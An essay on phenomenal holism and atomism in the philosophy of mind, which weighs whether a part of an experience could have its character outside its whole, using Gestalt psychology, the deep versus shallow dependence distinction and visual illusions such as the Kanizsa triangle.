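# Phenomenal Holism and Atomism: Does the Character of an Experience Depend on the Whole It Belongs To?

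## What does it mean for part of an experience to depend on the whole?

Phenomenal holism and phenomenal atomism are opposed views in the philosophy of mind about how the elements of conscious experience relate to one another. Someone might see a tree and hear a bell at the same time. Holists think that what it is like to hear the bell depends on the whole experience that the hearing is part of. Atomists think that the same hearing, with exactly the same feel, could have occurred in the dark, alongside the taste of an orange, or with no other experience at all.

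Anyone can try the question out by looking at a uniformly grey wall, covering part of it, and asking whether the rest now looks different. They can then ask whether the grey would look different if something nearby began to buzz. Most people will probably answer no to both questions, with more confidence about the buzz.

How the grey looks is a matter of *phenomenal character*, which is what it is like for a subject to have an experience. In *Intellectual Gestalts*, Chudnoff says that two experiences share a phenomenal character just in case what it is like to have one is the same as what it is like to have the other. A *total experience* is everything a subject experiences at one time, taken as a single state. Here it includes the grey, the buzz and the pressure of the chair. Seeing the grey is an *experiential part* of that state, and so is hearing the buzz.

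Philosophers call the relation between experiences that a person has together *co-consciousness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Consciousness* (2001) describes a driver at a red light who watches protesters cross the road while a song plays on the radio. There is something it is like for her to see the protesters, something it is like to hear the song, and something it is like to do both at once. In *Phenomenal Holism* (2010), the philosopher Barry Dainton counts any combination of elements within a total experience as a part of it and an experience in its own right, even an odd combination such as the buzz together with the left half of the wall. He also tentatively holds that co-consciousness is transitive, so if the grey is co-conscious with the buzz, and the buzz with an itch, then the grey is co-conscious with the itch. Michael Lockwood, among others, has argued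 that transitivity can fail, in which case a person might have no single total experience for the parts to depend on.

In the wall test, laying a hand over part of the wall gives the remaining grey new surroundings, including skin and an edge, so the test doesn't show how the grey looks without any surroundings. The test is still useful to the atomist, because if the grey looks exactly the same in both settings, its look doesn't depend on the first. But the comparison relies on memory, and a very small change could go unnoticed. A holist may also object that a blank wall is one of the least organised things a person can look at, so the result may not hold for more organised scenes.

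The intuitive case for atomism is that most changes in experience seem to affect the rest of it very little. When a person listening to a bell with closed eyes opens them and sees a tree and the sky, the bell does not seem to sound any different, and it is hard to see why it should. That the person is now also seeing something seems to be a fact about what accompanies the hearing, not about what the hearing is like.

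Holists start from other examples, and some of the best come from music. Depending on its role in a melody, the same tone can be the tonic, the home note on which a tune comes to rest, or the leading note, which lies just below the tonic and seems to strain upwards. According to the 2023 review *Prägnanz in visual perception*, Wertheimer, one of the founders of Gestalt psychology, used this case to argue that listeners hear each tone from the start in terms of its role in the whole. Someone who tries to imagine that upward strain in a tone with no key around it will probably fail. Chudnoff, who discusses visual cases, treats failures of this sort as evidence that no such isolated experience is possible.

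Atomists and holists agree that experiences can affect one another. A sudden noise can spoil a taste, for example, but one event can cause a change in another without the second depending on the first for its nature. Holists claim that the parts of an experience depend on the whole in the sense of *metaphysical dependence*, in which something holds in virtue of something else. A chess move is checkmate in virtue of the position on the board, but the position does not cause it to be checkmate. In much the same way, according to holists, the leading note has its strain in virtue of the tune.

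### Do experiences have parts at all?

William James argued in his *Principles of Psychology* (1890) that the thought of a whole sentence is not the sum of smaller thoughts of its words. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence to think about. However close together the men stand and however hard they concentrate, nobody is thinking the sentence. He later made the same point about the alphabet, arguing that consciousness of all twenty-six letters is a twenty-seventh fact, which replaces the simpler consciousness of each letter and does not contain it.

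The argument is weaker than James's example suggests. His twelve men are twelve subjects, but a defender of parts can say that the driver's seeing and hearing both belong to one subject from the outset, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The defender also doesn't have to claim that the parts come first and the total experience is built out of them, just as a wall has a left half and a right half even if nobody made it by joining two halves.

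The question about character still arises even if James is right to deny that experiences have parts. The encyclopedia suggests that those who reject experiential parts can speak of "experience-slices" instead and still have most of the same disputes about unity. The same approach works equally well for holism. Someone who describes the driver as having a single experience, with a visual and an auditory side, can still ask whether the auditory side could have been just as it is with a different visual side. From here on, this report assumes that experiences have parts in at least this thin sense. The dispute is about what fixes the character of those parts.

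### Hume's separable perceptions

The classic statement of atomism is in *Of personal identity*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). Hume was arguing against philosophers who believed in a simple and lasting self. When he looked inward he found only particular perceptions, of heat or cold, love or hatred, and he concluded that a mind is "a bundle or collection of different perceptions". The members of a mere bundle must be independent of each other, and Hume argued that perceptions are independent because they are different from one another, hence distinguishable, hence separable, and so "may exist separately". He applied this to both simultaneous and successive perceptions.

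Hume's claim is about existence, but it implies a claim about character. If the hearing of the bell could exist just as it is without any other perception, then nothing in its character requires another perception. A holist will question the step from *distinguishable* to *separable*. A listener can tell the pitch of a note from its loudness, yet could not hear a pitch with no loudness at all. So being able to pick out the bell within a total experience does not by itself show that the hearing could occur without the rest.

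Hume's atomism still allows perceptions to affect one another causally to any degree. He compared the mind to a republic, whose members stand in relations of cause and effect, and wrote that perceptions "influence, and modify each other". In an appendix to the *Treatise*, he admitted that he could not make something consistent with his principles, but he never made clear what. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may have been the strong appearance that consciousness is more than a bundle.

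James and the British idealist F. H. Bradley held the opposite view, that any element we can pick out in a state of mind gets some of its character from the whole in which it occurs. This fits James's example of the twelve men who each think of one word of a sentence. If the thought of the sentence replaces the thoughts of its words, we have no reason to expect a word to be present in the larger thought just as it was when someone thought of it alone.

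### Gestalt as an added quality

James's *Principles* appeared in the same year as *On 'Gestalt Qualities'*, the essay by the Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels that gave psychology the word *Gestalt*. In ordinary German, the word means roughly shape, structure or configuration (Smith 1998, *Gestalt Psychology*). Ehrenfels makes a comparison close to the one with the twelve men. In his version, one listener hears a melody of several notes, while as many other listeners hear one note each. Does the single listener have something in mind that the others, taken together, do not?

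Ehrenfels argued that a melody is more than the sum of its notes, and his argument did not rely on introspection. If a melody were only that sum, melodies would be similar to the extent that their notes were. But when the opening of the folk song *Muss i denn* is played in C major and then in F sharp major, anyone even slightly musical hears the same tune, although the two versions have no notes in common. If the notes of the C major version are instead played in a different order, each as often as before and to the same rhythm, the tune is lost. Ehrenfels considered the reply that a melody consists of the intervals between its notes, and pointed out that rearranging the same intervals also produces different melodies. Anyone who then insists on the exact order of the intervals has already accepted the Gestalt.

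The argument establishes that a melody is something over and above its notes, but not that the notes themselves depend on the melody. Ehrenfels defined a Gestalt quality as a positive content of consciousness that comes with a complex of "mutually separable" elements, each of which could be present to the mind independently. Hume could have accepted that definition by adding one more item to the bundle. In *Gestalt Theory*, Smith accordingly finds in Ehrenfels a basic commitment to elements, with the Gestalt quality as a further object alongside them. The Austrian school that grew out of Ehrenfels's essay broadly shared this view, holding that experience has structure because special qualities are present in addition to the sensations.

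### Gestalt as a whole that determines its parts

A different idea took hold in Germany two decades later, among the Berlin school psychologists Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler. In 1912 Wertheimer showed observers, including Köhler and Koffka, two lights a short distance apart that flashed alternately. Under the right conditions the observers saw movement from one light to the other, sometimes without seeing any object move. No separate sensation of either light accounts for this movement. Smith explains that for the Berlin school, a collection of sensory data *is* a Gestalt, rather than having one as an extra property, and the parts of such a whole can exist only as parts of a whole of that kind.

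The popular slogan that the whole is more than the sum of its parts therefore fits Ehrenfels better than the Berlin school. *When Geometry Constrains Vision* contrasts the slogan with Wertheimer's own claim that the structural laws of the whole determine the properties of each part. In a melody, this claim applies to the individual notes as well as the tune.

To make room for dependence on the whole, the Berlin psychologists had to reject a principle that Köhler named the *constancy hypothesis*. Sundqvist (2007) breaks it into three claims: genuine sense data depend only on the local stimulation of a sense organ; the same stimulation of the same small area always produces the same data; and a continuous change in stimulation produces a continuous change in sensation. If all three were true, one could work out a visual experience point by point from the light reaching the retina, and the surroundings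 of a point would make no difference to the sensation there.

Koffka (1922), in *Perception*, uses a puzzle from the psychologist Carl Stumpf to challenge the constancy hypothesis, the assumption that a given stimulus always produces the same sensation. Three stimuli *a*, *b* and *c*, such as three shades of grey, can be so similar that people judge *a* equal to *b* and *b* equal to *c*, but judge *a* and *c* to be different. If the constancy hypothesis is true, these judgements cannot all be right. Stumpf concluded that the sensations of *a* and *b* do differ, and that people fail to notice. Another psychologist, Hans Cornelius, had seen that the contradiction depends on the hypothesis. If *b* produces one sensation, *b*₁, next to *a*, and another, *b*₂, next to *c*, then *a*₁ = *b*₁ and *b*₂ = *c*₂ are compatible with a visible difference between *a* and *c* when those two are side by side.

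Koffka complained that defenders of the hypothesis could always rescue it. When the expected sensation did not appear, they said that the observer had misjudged it or had been attending to something else, and nobody could show they were wrong because nobody had laws of attention. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to a holist who, like Stumpf, appeals to something unnoticed and insists that the grey of the wall did change when the hand went up, only too slightly for anyone to notice.

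Koffka proposed a new description of how people compare greys. When two grey squares lie side by side on black cloth, an observer may see a single even oblong, a pair of brightness steps that rise from left to right, a pair that falls, or something vague that never settles. These four experiences match the four verdicts that people give in such experiments: equal, right brighter, left brighter and uncertain. As the difference between the squares grows, the observer goes from seeing an even surface to seeing steps with no true halfway stage, contrary to the third part of the constancy hypothesis. Koffka argued that a step, unlike a plank, is what it is only in its place on a stair. Likewise, the parts of a perceived whole are what they are through their "member-character", their place in that whole.

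He found support in Köhler's experiments with hens, chimpanzees and a three-year-old child. Köhler trained them to take food from the lighter of two greys, then offered them that same grey together with a lighter one. If they had learned to respond to one particular shade, they should have stayed with it, but in the great majority of trials they chose the new, lighter grey. This is strong evidence against the idea that they had simply linked a reward to a single sensation. It is much less clear that the result favours the Berlin school over the Austrian one, because an animal that perceives two separable greys, and also a brightness relation between them, would behave the same way.

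The case against the constancy hypothesis has a similar gap. That hypothesis connects stimuli with experiences, and its failure shows that the same piece of grey card can look different in different surroundings. Atomism about character concerns the experience itself. It claims that this very look could occur elsewhere, perhaps produced by another card. Koffka warned his critics not to confuse their sensations with their stimuli, and an atomist can give him the same warning. The comparison with the stair does threaten atomism, if being a step is part of how the grey looks and not merely a description of where it lies.

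### Sprigge and the painted eye

The philosopher Aron Gurwitsch brought Gestalt ideas into phenomenology, the study of experience as the subject lives through it. He stated the Berlin thesis in its full strength, that a part of a Gestalt exists only in the role it plays there. The British philosopher Timothy Sprigge gave the most sweeping modern version in *The Vindication of Absolute Idealism* (1983). One of his examples is an eye in a painting. Seen as part of the face, the eye has a look that, in Sprigge's view, could occur only as part of a whole of much the same kind. Someone who copied the brushstrokes onto a bare canvas would see a shape that resembles the eye but has a different character.

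Sprigge also had a more general motive. He believed that nobody can conceive of two things as really related without conceiving of them as joined in a whole, and he went on to conclude that all experiences belong to one cosmic experience. Dainton rightly separates this from the question at hand. Even if related things always form a whole, it doesn't follow that the whole affects what its parts are like; two bricks in a wall may be exactly as they were before they were laid. The case for holism about character therefore has to come from experience itself. The painted eye is a favourable example, since a face is about as tightly organised as anything people see. But Sprigge's claim covers every part of every total experience, including the patch of grey beside the buzz.

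## How strong are the rival claims, and what would test them?

Sprigge claimed that the face affects how the painted eye looks, and also that nothing could look exactly that way outside a face of much the same kind. Someone can accept the first claim and still think that the same look could occur elsewhere. Much of the dispute between holists and atomists depends on distinguishing these claims.

### Deep and shallow dependence

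Suppose a schoolgirl is cheerful because of her classmates and is also the tallest in her class. She would not have been cheerful with duller classmates, but a holiday away from them could have made her cheerful in exactly the same way. She could not, however, be the tallest in her class without a class.

Now take a part of an experience that has a certain character, C, and belongs to a whole of a certain kind, K. Its character has a *shallow dependence* on the whole, like the girl's cheerfulness, if two things are true:

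- If the whole had not been of kind K, the part would not have had character C.
- An experience with exactly character C could still occur alone, or in a whole of some other kind.

The character has a *deep dependence* on the whole if no experience could have character C without belonging to a whole of kind K. In both cases, replacing the whole with one of another kind would change the part. The disagreement is only about whether C could occur outside a whole of kind K. Dainton, as Chudnoff quotes him, draws much the same distinction between Strong and Weak Impingement.

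Atomism about character is the view that each part of an experience could occur with exactly the same character alone or in a different kind of whole. Shallow dependence is therefore compatible with atomism, however common or large the effects are. This is easy to miss because the literature uses "holism" for several different claims. Dainton writes that interference between the senses supports holism "in one of its guises", though not in its strong form. Fürst (2021), in *Phenomenal Holism and Cognitive Phenomenology*, uses "weak phenomenal holism" for the claim that the sensory parts of an experience affect one another causally. Chuard (2020), in *Experiential holism in time*, uses "weak holism" for the view that some features of a whole experience go beyond what its parts determine. An atomist about character can accept both weak holisms.

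Chuard points out a problem for deep dependence: if a part has its character only in virtue of the whole, then that character is apparently not intrinsic, although philosophers usually assume that phenomenal characters are. What it is like to hear a bell, for example, seems to be a matter of how the hearing is in itself, whereas being the tallest in the class is a relation to other people. Holists also can't make their view true by counting "being part of such a whole" as an element of the character, because everyone, including atomists, agrees that nothing can have that property outside such a whole.

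### All parts or some, and dependence of what sort?

Sprigge was a complete holist, who thought that every part of every total experience depends deeply on its whole. Partial holists think this only of some parts. Chudnoff has used the name "Phenomenal Holism" for both kinds of claim. In *Intellectual Gestalts*, it is the claim that *some* phenomenal characters can occur only in parts of certain wholes, but in *Gurwitsch's Phenomenal Holism* (Chudnoff 2012), it is the claim that *all* the parts of a total experience depend on that experience. Atomism is false if even one part depends deeply on its whole. A part that could occur elsewhere just as it is would refute complete holism but not partial holism, which is much harder to refute.

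A part may also depend on its whole in some respects and not in others. Chuard notes that a holist about melody may think a note's harmonic role depends on the tune while its pitch and duration do not. An atomist cannot answer this holist by showing that the pitch could occur elsewhere, because atomism requires *exactly* the same character to be possible elsewhere. A single deeply dependent element is therefore enough to make atomism false.

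Deep dependence is a claim about what could not possibly occur, so showing that something never occurs does not establish it. Chuard discusses the suggestion that human brains may never produce a brief experience entirely on its own, which an atomist could accept as a fact about brains. Even if human experience has deeply dependent parts, as it might when we hear melodies or see faces, it would not follow that all possible experiences do. Some simpler creature might have only a dull ache and a dim glow that do not depend on each other. Fürst attributes to Dainton the strongest combination of views, that all the parts of all experiences are necessarily interdependent, although Dainton says his 2010 article only outlines a case for such a general claim.

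Holists mean metaphysical rather than causal dependence, but a feature can depend metaphysically on something and still be possible without it. Chudnoff gives the example of a car that is illegally parked in virtue of standing next to a fire hydrant. A car can also be illegally parked away from any hydrant, for instance across the entrance to a fire station. So a holist who shows that the eye has its look in virtue of the face still has to show that nothing else could give it the same look.

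### Independent parts, and wholes that are nothing more

People often confuse two claims that are both called atomism. One is that the parts of an experience are independent of the whole and of each other. The other is that the whole is nothing more than its parts and their arrangement. Ehrenfels accepted that the notes of a melody are independent but held that the melody is something more than the notes.

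Chuard holds nearly the reverse view. He complains that holists often show only that one part of an experience influences another, and then attribute that influence to the whole. A brick in a house supports the brick above it and may crack the one below, but the bricks and their arrangement still completely determine the house's weight and shape. Likewise, hearing one note may affect how we hear the next without the melody as a whole having any effect. Chuard is writing about experience over time, but the distinction applies equally to a single moment.

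This complaint does not count against holism about character as defined above. If the strain in a leading note could not occur unless the listener also heard a certain chord, it could occur only in wholes that contain the chord. That is deep dependence, even though a neighbouring part makes the difference. Whether the whole or the neighbours fix a part's character is a separate question. Lee (2014), in *Experiences and their Parts*, makes a related point in defence of those who reject holism. Holists, as Lee describes them, think of experience as a field whose parts depend on the whole for their existence. One can reject this picture without accepting everything that the metaphor of building blocks suggests.

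These disagreements are real only if both sides mean the same thing by "part". Chuard (2023), in *Experiential parts*, warns that if holists define parts as things that derive from the whole, they and the atomists may be talking about different things. Both sides can avoid this problem by starting from a neutral description, such as "the part of the experience that presents the bell", and then arguing about what that part's character depends on.

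### From character to existence

Gurwitsch claimed that the parts of a Gestalt could not *exist* outside it, which goes further than saying that they could not have the same character. Chudnoff shows how to get from one claim to the other:

1. No experience could have character C without belonging to a whole of kind K.
2. This part has character C, and could not have existed with a different character.
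3. So this part could not have existed without belonging to a whole of kind K.

The argument is valid. Its second premise is *essentialism about character*, which Chudnoff assumes without much argument. The premise fits his definition of an experience as an instance of a fully specific phenomenal property, because an instance of one property could hardly have been an instance of another. Tim Bayne has a similar conception in *Phenomenal Unity* (2010), where he tells experiences apart by whose they are, when they occur and what phenomenal property they involve. But a principle for telling experiences apart does not by itself prove essentialism. If two sisters differ in height, they are two people, yet either could have grown taller.

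In *Intellectual Gestalts*, Chudnoff brings out what essentialism commits us to by comparing two drawings, both of which contain a diamond. In drawing A, the diamond looks like the area where two hexagons overlap. In drawing B, it looks like a figure drawn inside a single hexagon. Suppose that someone is looking at A but could have been looking at B, and consider the part of their experience that presents the diamond. Three claims about this part are tempting:

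- It could have been part of the experience of B.
- If it had been, it would have had a different character.
- It has its character essentially.

These claims cannot all be true. The first two imply that the same part could have had a different character, which essentialism rules out. Chudnoff treats essentialism as non-negotiable and finds it plausible that the diamond would have looked different in B, so he denies that this part could have belonged to the experience of B. Looking at B would have produced another diamond-presenting part, similar in some ways. Someone less attached to essentialism can say that the same part would have been present but with a different character. A thoroughgoing atomist would probably deny that the part's own character would have been different, and attribute the difference between the two experiences to something else.

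Holism about character does not depend on whether a new whole would alter the part or replace it. If the look of the diamond in A can occur only where there are overlapping shapes, that is so either way. But essentialism does affect how we should understand the definition of shallow dependence. If essentialism is true, "the part would not have had character C" should mean that the part in its place would have had some other character.

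Also, the argument shows only that the part needs *some* whole of kind K, not that it needs the particular whole it is in. Metaphysicians call a need for one particular thing rigid dependence, and a need for something of a certain kind generic dependence. An orchestra, for example, depends generically on a conductor, because it needs one but can survive a change of conductor. *The Special Phenomenal Composition Question* (Thiel 2017) treats the two kinds of dependence as separate options for the parts of consciousness.

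### Does the whole come first?

Chudnoff's 2012 article also distinguishes Phenomenal Holism from a stronger view, Phenomenal Monism. An experience is *basic* if it does not metaphysically depend on any other experience the subject has at the time. Phenomenal Holism is the claim that every part of a total experience metaphysically depends on the whole. Phenomenal Monism combines this with the claim that the total experience is basic. A holist who is not a monist can say that the total experience also depends on its parts, in which case no experience is basic.

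Holism can be used to argue for monism. Chudnoff's case for holism, which starts from attention, implies that all the experiences within a total experience depend on one another. Suppose also that every total experience includes at least one basic experience, and that a basic experience depends only on things it overlaps. Then no mere part can be basic, because each part depends on some other part, and only the total experience is left. Chudnoff doubts that there has to be a basic experience, and I think he is right to. Experiences presumably depend on brain states, so the chain of dependence can end there.

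Chuard argues that if parts have their characters essentially, then presumably wholes do too. The character of hearing a bell while seeing a tree includes the sound of the bell, so this total experience could not have existed without a part that sounds like that. Essentialism therefore makes the whole depend on its parts as much as it makes the parts depend on the whole, so Phenomenal Monism can't be derived from it. Phenomenal Holism allows dependence in both directions, but this conflicts with Chuard's claim that if one thing determines another in a given respect, the second can't also determine the first in that respect. Chuard accepts mutual dependence only in different respects, as when the function of a hand depends on the arm while the weight of the arm depends partly on the hand. In Chudnoff's interdependence, the experiences depend on each other in the same respect, since each needs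 the others in order to exist.

Bayne (2010), in *The Quilt of Consciousness*, defends a holism about what makes experiences conscious rather than about their character. He argues that the components of a conscious field are conscious only as components of that field, while his opponents think that the field is made up of states that are conscious independently. Even if Bayne is right, and hearing a bell is conscious only as part of a field, the bell might sound the same whether the field also includes seeing a tree or feeling a toothache. Conversely, someone could think that hearing the bell would be conscious on its own, but that the bell would then sound different. Bayne's view therefore needs separate evidence, which he draws mainly from the unity of consciousness.

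### How similar must the wholes be?

The strength of a claim of deep dependence depends on how narrow kind K is. Dainton defines Strong Impingement in terms of wholes of "the same or similar type", and Chudnoff refers to wholes that are "largely similar".

Suppose that someone hears a bell while an itch slowly fades. The whole experience is slightly different at each moment, so if wholes must match exactly for their deeply dependent parts to match, the sound of the bell must be different too, along with every other such part. If a person's total experiences never repeat exactly, complete holism of this kind implies that nobody ever has the same sensation twice.

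At the other extreme, K could include every whole that has at least one other part. The bell could then sound exactly the same alongside any sight, taste or thought, but it could not be heard without some other experience. This still counts as deep dependence, but an atomist would lose very little by conceding it, and it is nothing like what Sprigge had in mind.

The interesting versions lie in between and must describe K without mentioning C. If K is defined as "wholes that contain a part with character C", then C trivially occurs only in wholes of kind K. Chudnoff does better by requiring a part to play a similar *role* in a similar whole. For the diamond in drawing A, this could mean being the shared area of two overlapping shapes. That requirement would still be met if the shapes were octagons or the paper were blue.

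Chudnoff does not think that a holist has to draw the boundary exactly, which seems fair if the aim is only to show that a boundary exists. But without any boundary the view becomes hard to refute, because a holist can respond to any apparent counterexample by saying that the new whole was similar enough. The holist also cannot say that any whole similar to one that contains C can contain C as well. If a portrait can contain C, a landscape could then contain it too, because a long series of small changes can turn one into the other.

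### Two tests

One way to test these views is to *vary the rest*. Experimenters keep the source of one part as steady as possible, change something else in the experience, and check whether the part's character changes. Another is to *transfer the part*. Experimenters try to produce exactly the character the part had in its original whole, either alone or in a different kind of whole. For an essentialist, this transfers only the character, not the part itself. Experimenters may adjust the stimulus as much as they like to get a match, because atomism about character concerns what the experience is like, not what causes it.

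Suppose a listener hears a mellow cello note in a room lit by a green lamp. In one trial, the lamp turns red. In another, the lamp goes out, and an engineer adjusts the note to try to recover exactly the mellow sound the listener heard before. The table shows what should happen on four views about how the note's character depends on the light.

| If the note's character has... | Vary the rest: green light turns red | Transfer the part: adjusted note in the dark |
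|---|---|---|
| no dependence on the light | It stays the same | An exact match is possible, even with no adjustment |
| shallow dependence on green light | It changes | An exact match is possible, perhaps after adjustment |
| deep dependence on green light | It changes | No exact match is possible |
| deep dependence on some light or other | It may stay the same | No exact match is possible |

If the note changes with the lamp, it must depend on the light in some way, but only the transfer can show whether the dependence is deep or shallow. If turning the lamp red makes no difference, as in the last row, atomists still can't rule out that the note depends deeply on the light, because the whole may not have changed enough to leave kind K.

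A real match in the dark would refute deep dependence on the light. A failed transfer would be weaker evidence, because the engineer might just not have found the right sound. The match must be in character, since two experiences can present the same thing, such as a white triangle, and still differ in *how* they present it. Chudnoff makes this point in reply to apparent counterexamples from Bayne and Dainton.

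When nobody can carry out a transfer in practice, philosophers often try to imagine it. Chudnoff asks readers to focus on how the diamond looks in drawing A and then to imagine that look on its own. He expects them to fail, and takes the failure as evidence of deep dependence. Dainton has suggested that people who try this end up thinking of the character of the whole experience, which they cannot imagine without the whole. Chudnoff answers that we can easily single out the right thing in thought, as "the character of the part that presents a diamond". If we have trouble only when we try to isolate it in imagination, he argues, then Dainton has granted the main premise of Chudnoff's argument.

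This answer seems to me only partly successful. I can think about "the shortest spy in Europe" without being able to picture the right person, and I may be able to refer to the diamond's look without being able to imagine it by itself. We may also be unable to imagine something that is possible. Hardly anyone can picture a figure with exactly a thousand sides, but one could certainly exist.

### Unnoticed differences

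Both tests rely on people's reports of whether two experiences are alike, and people can overlook differences. Atomists who think that neighbouring greys don't affect each other's look must conclude from Stumpf's puzzle about the three greys, as Stumpf did, that people miss real differences between greys they judge equal. These atomists therefore cannot treat "I noticed no change" as proof that there was none.

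Slow changes are easy to miss. Chuard discusses the hour hand of a clock, which moves too little in a few seconds for anyone to notice. The character of a sound could also drift unnoticed while a person's surroundings gradually change. People can also report a change that didn't happen. When the lamp turns red, the total experience changes, and a listener might mistake this for a change in the note.

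Failing to notice a difference can still be good evidence about its size. Suppose the listener reliably detects very small changes to the cello note itself but detects nothing when only the colour of the lamp changes. Then any effect of the lamp on how the note sounds is probably smaller than the changes the listener can detect. This would be strong evidence against a holist who says the colour of the light makes a striking difference to the note, but much weaker evidence against one who says the difference is minute.

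## Do Gestalt effects tie a part's character to its whole?

Few people would expect seeing a lamp to make much difference to how a cello note sounds. Holists have a stronger case with drawings in which a line or patch looks different when its neighbours change. The question is whether the part could look that way only in that drawing.

### Lines with fins and lines in groups

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two horizontal lines are equally long, but one has ordinary arrowheads, with fins that fold back along the line, and the other has fins that open outwards. Most people see the second line as longer. Dainton, in *Stream of Consciousness* (2000), printed two plain lines of unequal length underneath the illusion to show roughly how the upper pair look to him. So a line without fins can have the same apparent length if someone draws it a little longer or shorter. This is a successful transfer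 with an adjusted stimulus, so the apparent length depends on the fins only shallowly. Dainton also mentions evidence that people who grow up without straight walls and corners around them are less prone to the illusion. If so, it probably comes from how particular nervous systems handle light, and not from the nature of experience.

His next case is harder. Six identical vertical lines stand side by side at equal distances. Someone who stares at them will probably see them form three pairs, like railway tracks from above, and then two groups of three, like a pair of gates. The experience changes even though the lines on the page stay the same. Köhler thought that in such cases we experience the order itself as well as the things ordered. Dainton replies that we see only the lines, arranged in one familiar way or another. He then considers how the line on the far right looks when it belongs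 to a group of three, and sees no reason why a line that looked exactly like that couldn't appear by itself.

Dainton admits that the right-hand line may look slightly thicker and denser in a pair than in a group of three. He suggests that evenly spaced lines don't really support either grouping, so the visual system has to distort them a little to make them fit. If he is right, a slightly thicker line printed on its own should be able to look just as thick.

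To show that grouping alone needn't change a line, Dainton replaces the ink with six matchsticks. He leaves the right-hand match in place, removes two of the others, and uses the remaining three to complete a square. He expects that anyone who keeps looking at the right-hand match will see no change in it, because the square is made of real matches and the visual system has nothing to distort. A holist can object that the match now looks like the side of a square. Dainton would locate that difference in the region around the match. He points out that when a whole changes, at least one part must change, but it doesn't follow that every part does. He is right, but this doesn't prove that the match looks the same.

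Dainton treats Sprigge's painted eye similarly. He shows two identical drawings of an eye, one in the face of a cow and the other behind a peephole. The cow's eye looks mild and the other looks alarmed, even menacing, but nobody could tell them apart with the cow's face covered. He attributes most of the difference to the emotions and judgements that the whole picture prompts, and allows at most a slight, shallow difference in how the eye itself looks. This explanation is plausible for a judgement such as "this animal means no harm". It is less convincing for the first glance, because the eye behind the peephole may look menacing before the viewer has formed any opinion about its owner.

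### The triangle that is not on the page

The Kanizsa triangle is the hardest case for Dainton. Three black discs lie on white paper at the corners of an imaginary triangle. Each disc is missing a wedge, and the gaps face inwards so that their edges line up. Most people see a white triangle lying on top of three complete discs. According to the Illusions Index's *Kanizsa Triangle*, they see it as bounded by an apparent contour of brightness, although the page contains no such triangle.

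If someone covers two of the discs, the triangle vanishes. Dainton notes that this is still compatible with shallow dependence. But he is impressed that the triangle's edges seem to run across plain white paper between the discs, and he finds it hard to see how anything else could produce exactly this combination of effects. He therefore concedes that this may be a real case of deep dependence, though he thinks such cases are rare.

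Bayne disagreed in *Co-consciousness*, his 2001 review of Dainton's book. He suggested that if readers cut out the white triangle and lay it on almost any solid background, they will have the same type of white-triangle experience in very different surroundings. Chudnoff tried this by printing a white triangle on a black patch. He replies that the triangle among the discs seems to hover above them, while the one on the patch looks like a hole cut in it, so the two experiences differ in content. He adds that even if they presented exactly the same thing, they might present it in different ways.

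Chudnoff is right about the triangle on the black patch, but an atomist can choose a better example. A triangle only slightly brighter than its white background would have softer edges, and a stereoscope, which shows each eye a slightly different picture, could make it appear to float. Viewers could adjust its brightness and depth until it looked as much as possible like the illusory triangle. Bayne would have his match if they could no longer tell the two apart, but Dainton's concession would seem justified if they always could.

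A disc with a missing wedge looks notched on its own, but in the Kanizsa figure the same shape looks like a whole disc with a corner of the triangle lying over it. Chudnoff also holds that the experience of the lower left disc could not have this character without experiences of the other two discs.

That answer seems too strong. If the corner of a white card covers part of a single black disc, the disc will look partly hidden even with no other discs in sight. This look seems to require something that appears to be in front. That could still be deep dependence, but on a very broad kind of whole, which also includes a coin half under a newspaper. An atomist who wants to avoid even this must say that the part of the experience that presents the disc has no "partly hidden" look of its own. On this view, only the larger part, which presents both the disc and its cover, presents one thing as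 hidden by another.

The same question arises for Chudnoff's diamond, which looks like an overlap of two hexagons in one drawing and like a figure inside a single hexagon in the other. A viewer could also see the first drawing as one eleven-sided shape with a diamond inside it, but two hexagons are simpler, and Wertheimer's law of Prägnanz predicts that people will see the simplest and most regular organisation that the conditions allow. Chudnoff rightly distinguishes this Gestalt explanation from his own claim. The simplicity of the whole may well explain why the diamond looks like an overlap, but it doesn't settle whether anything could look that way elsewhere.

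### Same content, different mode of presentation

An equilateral triangle can seem to point towards any of its three corners, though only towards one at a time. The direction often flips when the triangle is alone. When three triangles stand in a row inside a box, each with one corner facing along the row, people tend to see all of them pointing that way. Dainton grants that the row influences how each triangle looks, but says that a single triangle, which he draws inside a circle, can look just like one of them if the viewer waits until it seems to point the same way.

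Chudnoff replies that both experiences may present a triangle that points to the right, but under different *modes of presentation*. A walker can think of the same direction as "north" or as "towards the church". Similarly, the viewer might see the lone triangle as pointing at three o'clock on the circle and the triangle in the row as pointing along the row. If so, the two experiences could have the same content but differ in character.

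This reply works as a defence, because Dainton needs a match in character. It is much weaker as evidence for holism, because a holist could give the same reply to any proposed match. For example, someone could insist that the Müller-Lyer line looks long *relative to its fins*, and that no plain line could look long in that way. If an unspecified difference in mode always counts as a difference in character, no transfer can succeed, and the holist has assumed the conclusion. To avoid this, Chudnoff needs independent reasons to think that the row gives the triangle a different frame of reference, and that this difference affects what it is like to see the triangle.

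Chudnoff makes a related argument about Rubin's vase, a picture that people can see either as a white vase on a black ground or as two black faces on a white one. Gurwitsch wrote that such a figure could move to another ground without losing its "phenomenal identity", which is awkward for a holist. Chudnoff takes him to mean only that the content would be the same, and says that the *manner* in which the experience presents the vase would still depend on the ground. So he recognises two sorts of Gestalt. In the Kanizsa figure, the whole fixes what the experience of a disc presents, while in Rubin's vase it fixes only how the experience presents the vase. The claim about the vase needs the same independent support as the claim about the triangles.

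### What experiments on triangles measure

The psychologist Stephen Palmer had found that when a triangle is in a row, people tend to see it point along the row if the row follows one of the triangle's axes of symmetry, and at right angles to the row if the row runs along one of its sides. Bucher and Palmer (1985), in *Effects of motion on perceived pointing of ambiguous triangles*, tested whether movement has similar effects. They showed sixteen students a triangle that either stayed still or moved in a straight line for one second. The students pushed a joystick in the direction in which they first saw the triangle point, choosing among twelve marked directions.

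When the triangle moved along an axis of symmetry, the students saw it point along that axis more often than when it stayed still, especially if it was moving towards the corner on that axis. If motion had no effect, a difference as large as the one for motion towards the corner would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Motion parallel to a side produced no such effect. Bucher and Palmer suggest that symmetry explains the difference, since motion along an axis makes a symmetrical event and motion along a side doesn't. They worried that the students might have been choosing how to see the triangle or guessing what the experimenters wanted, so they ran a second experiment in which observers had to discriminate between directions. The relation between motion and symmetry again affected the results.

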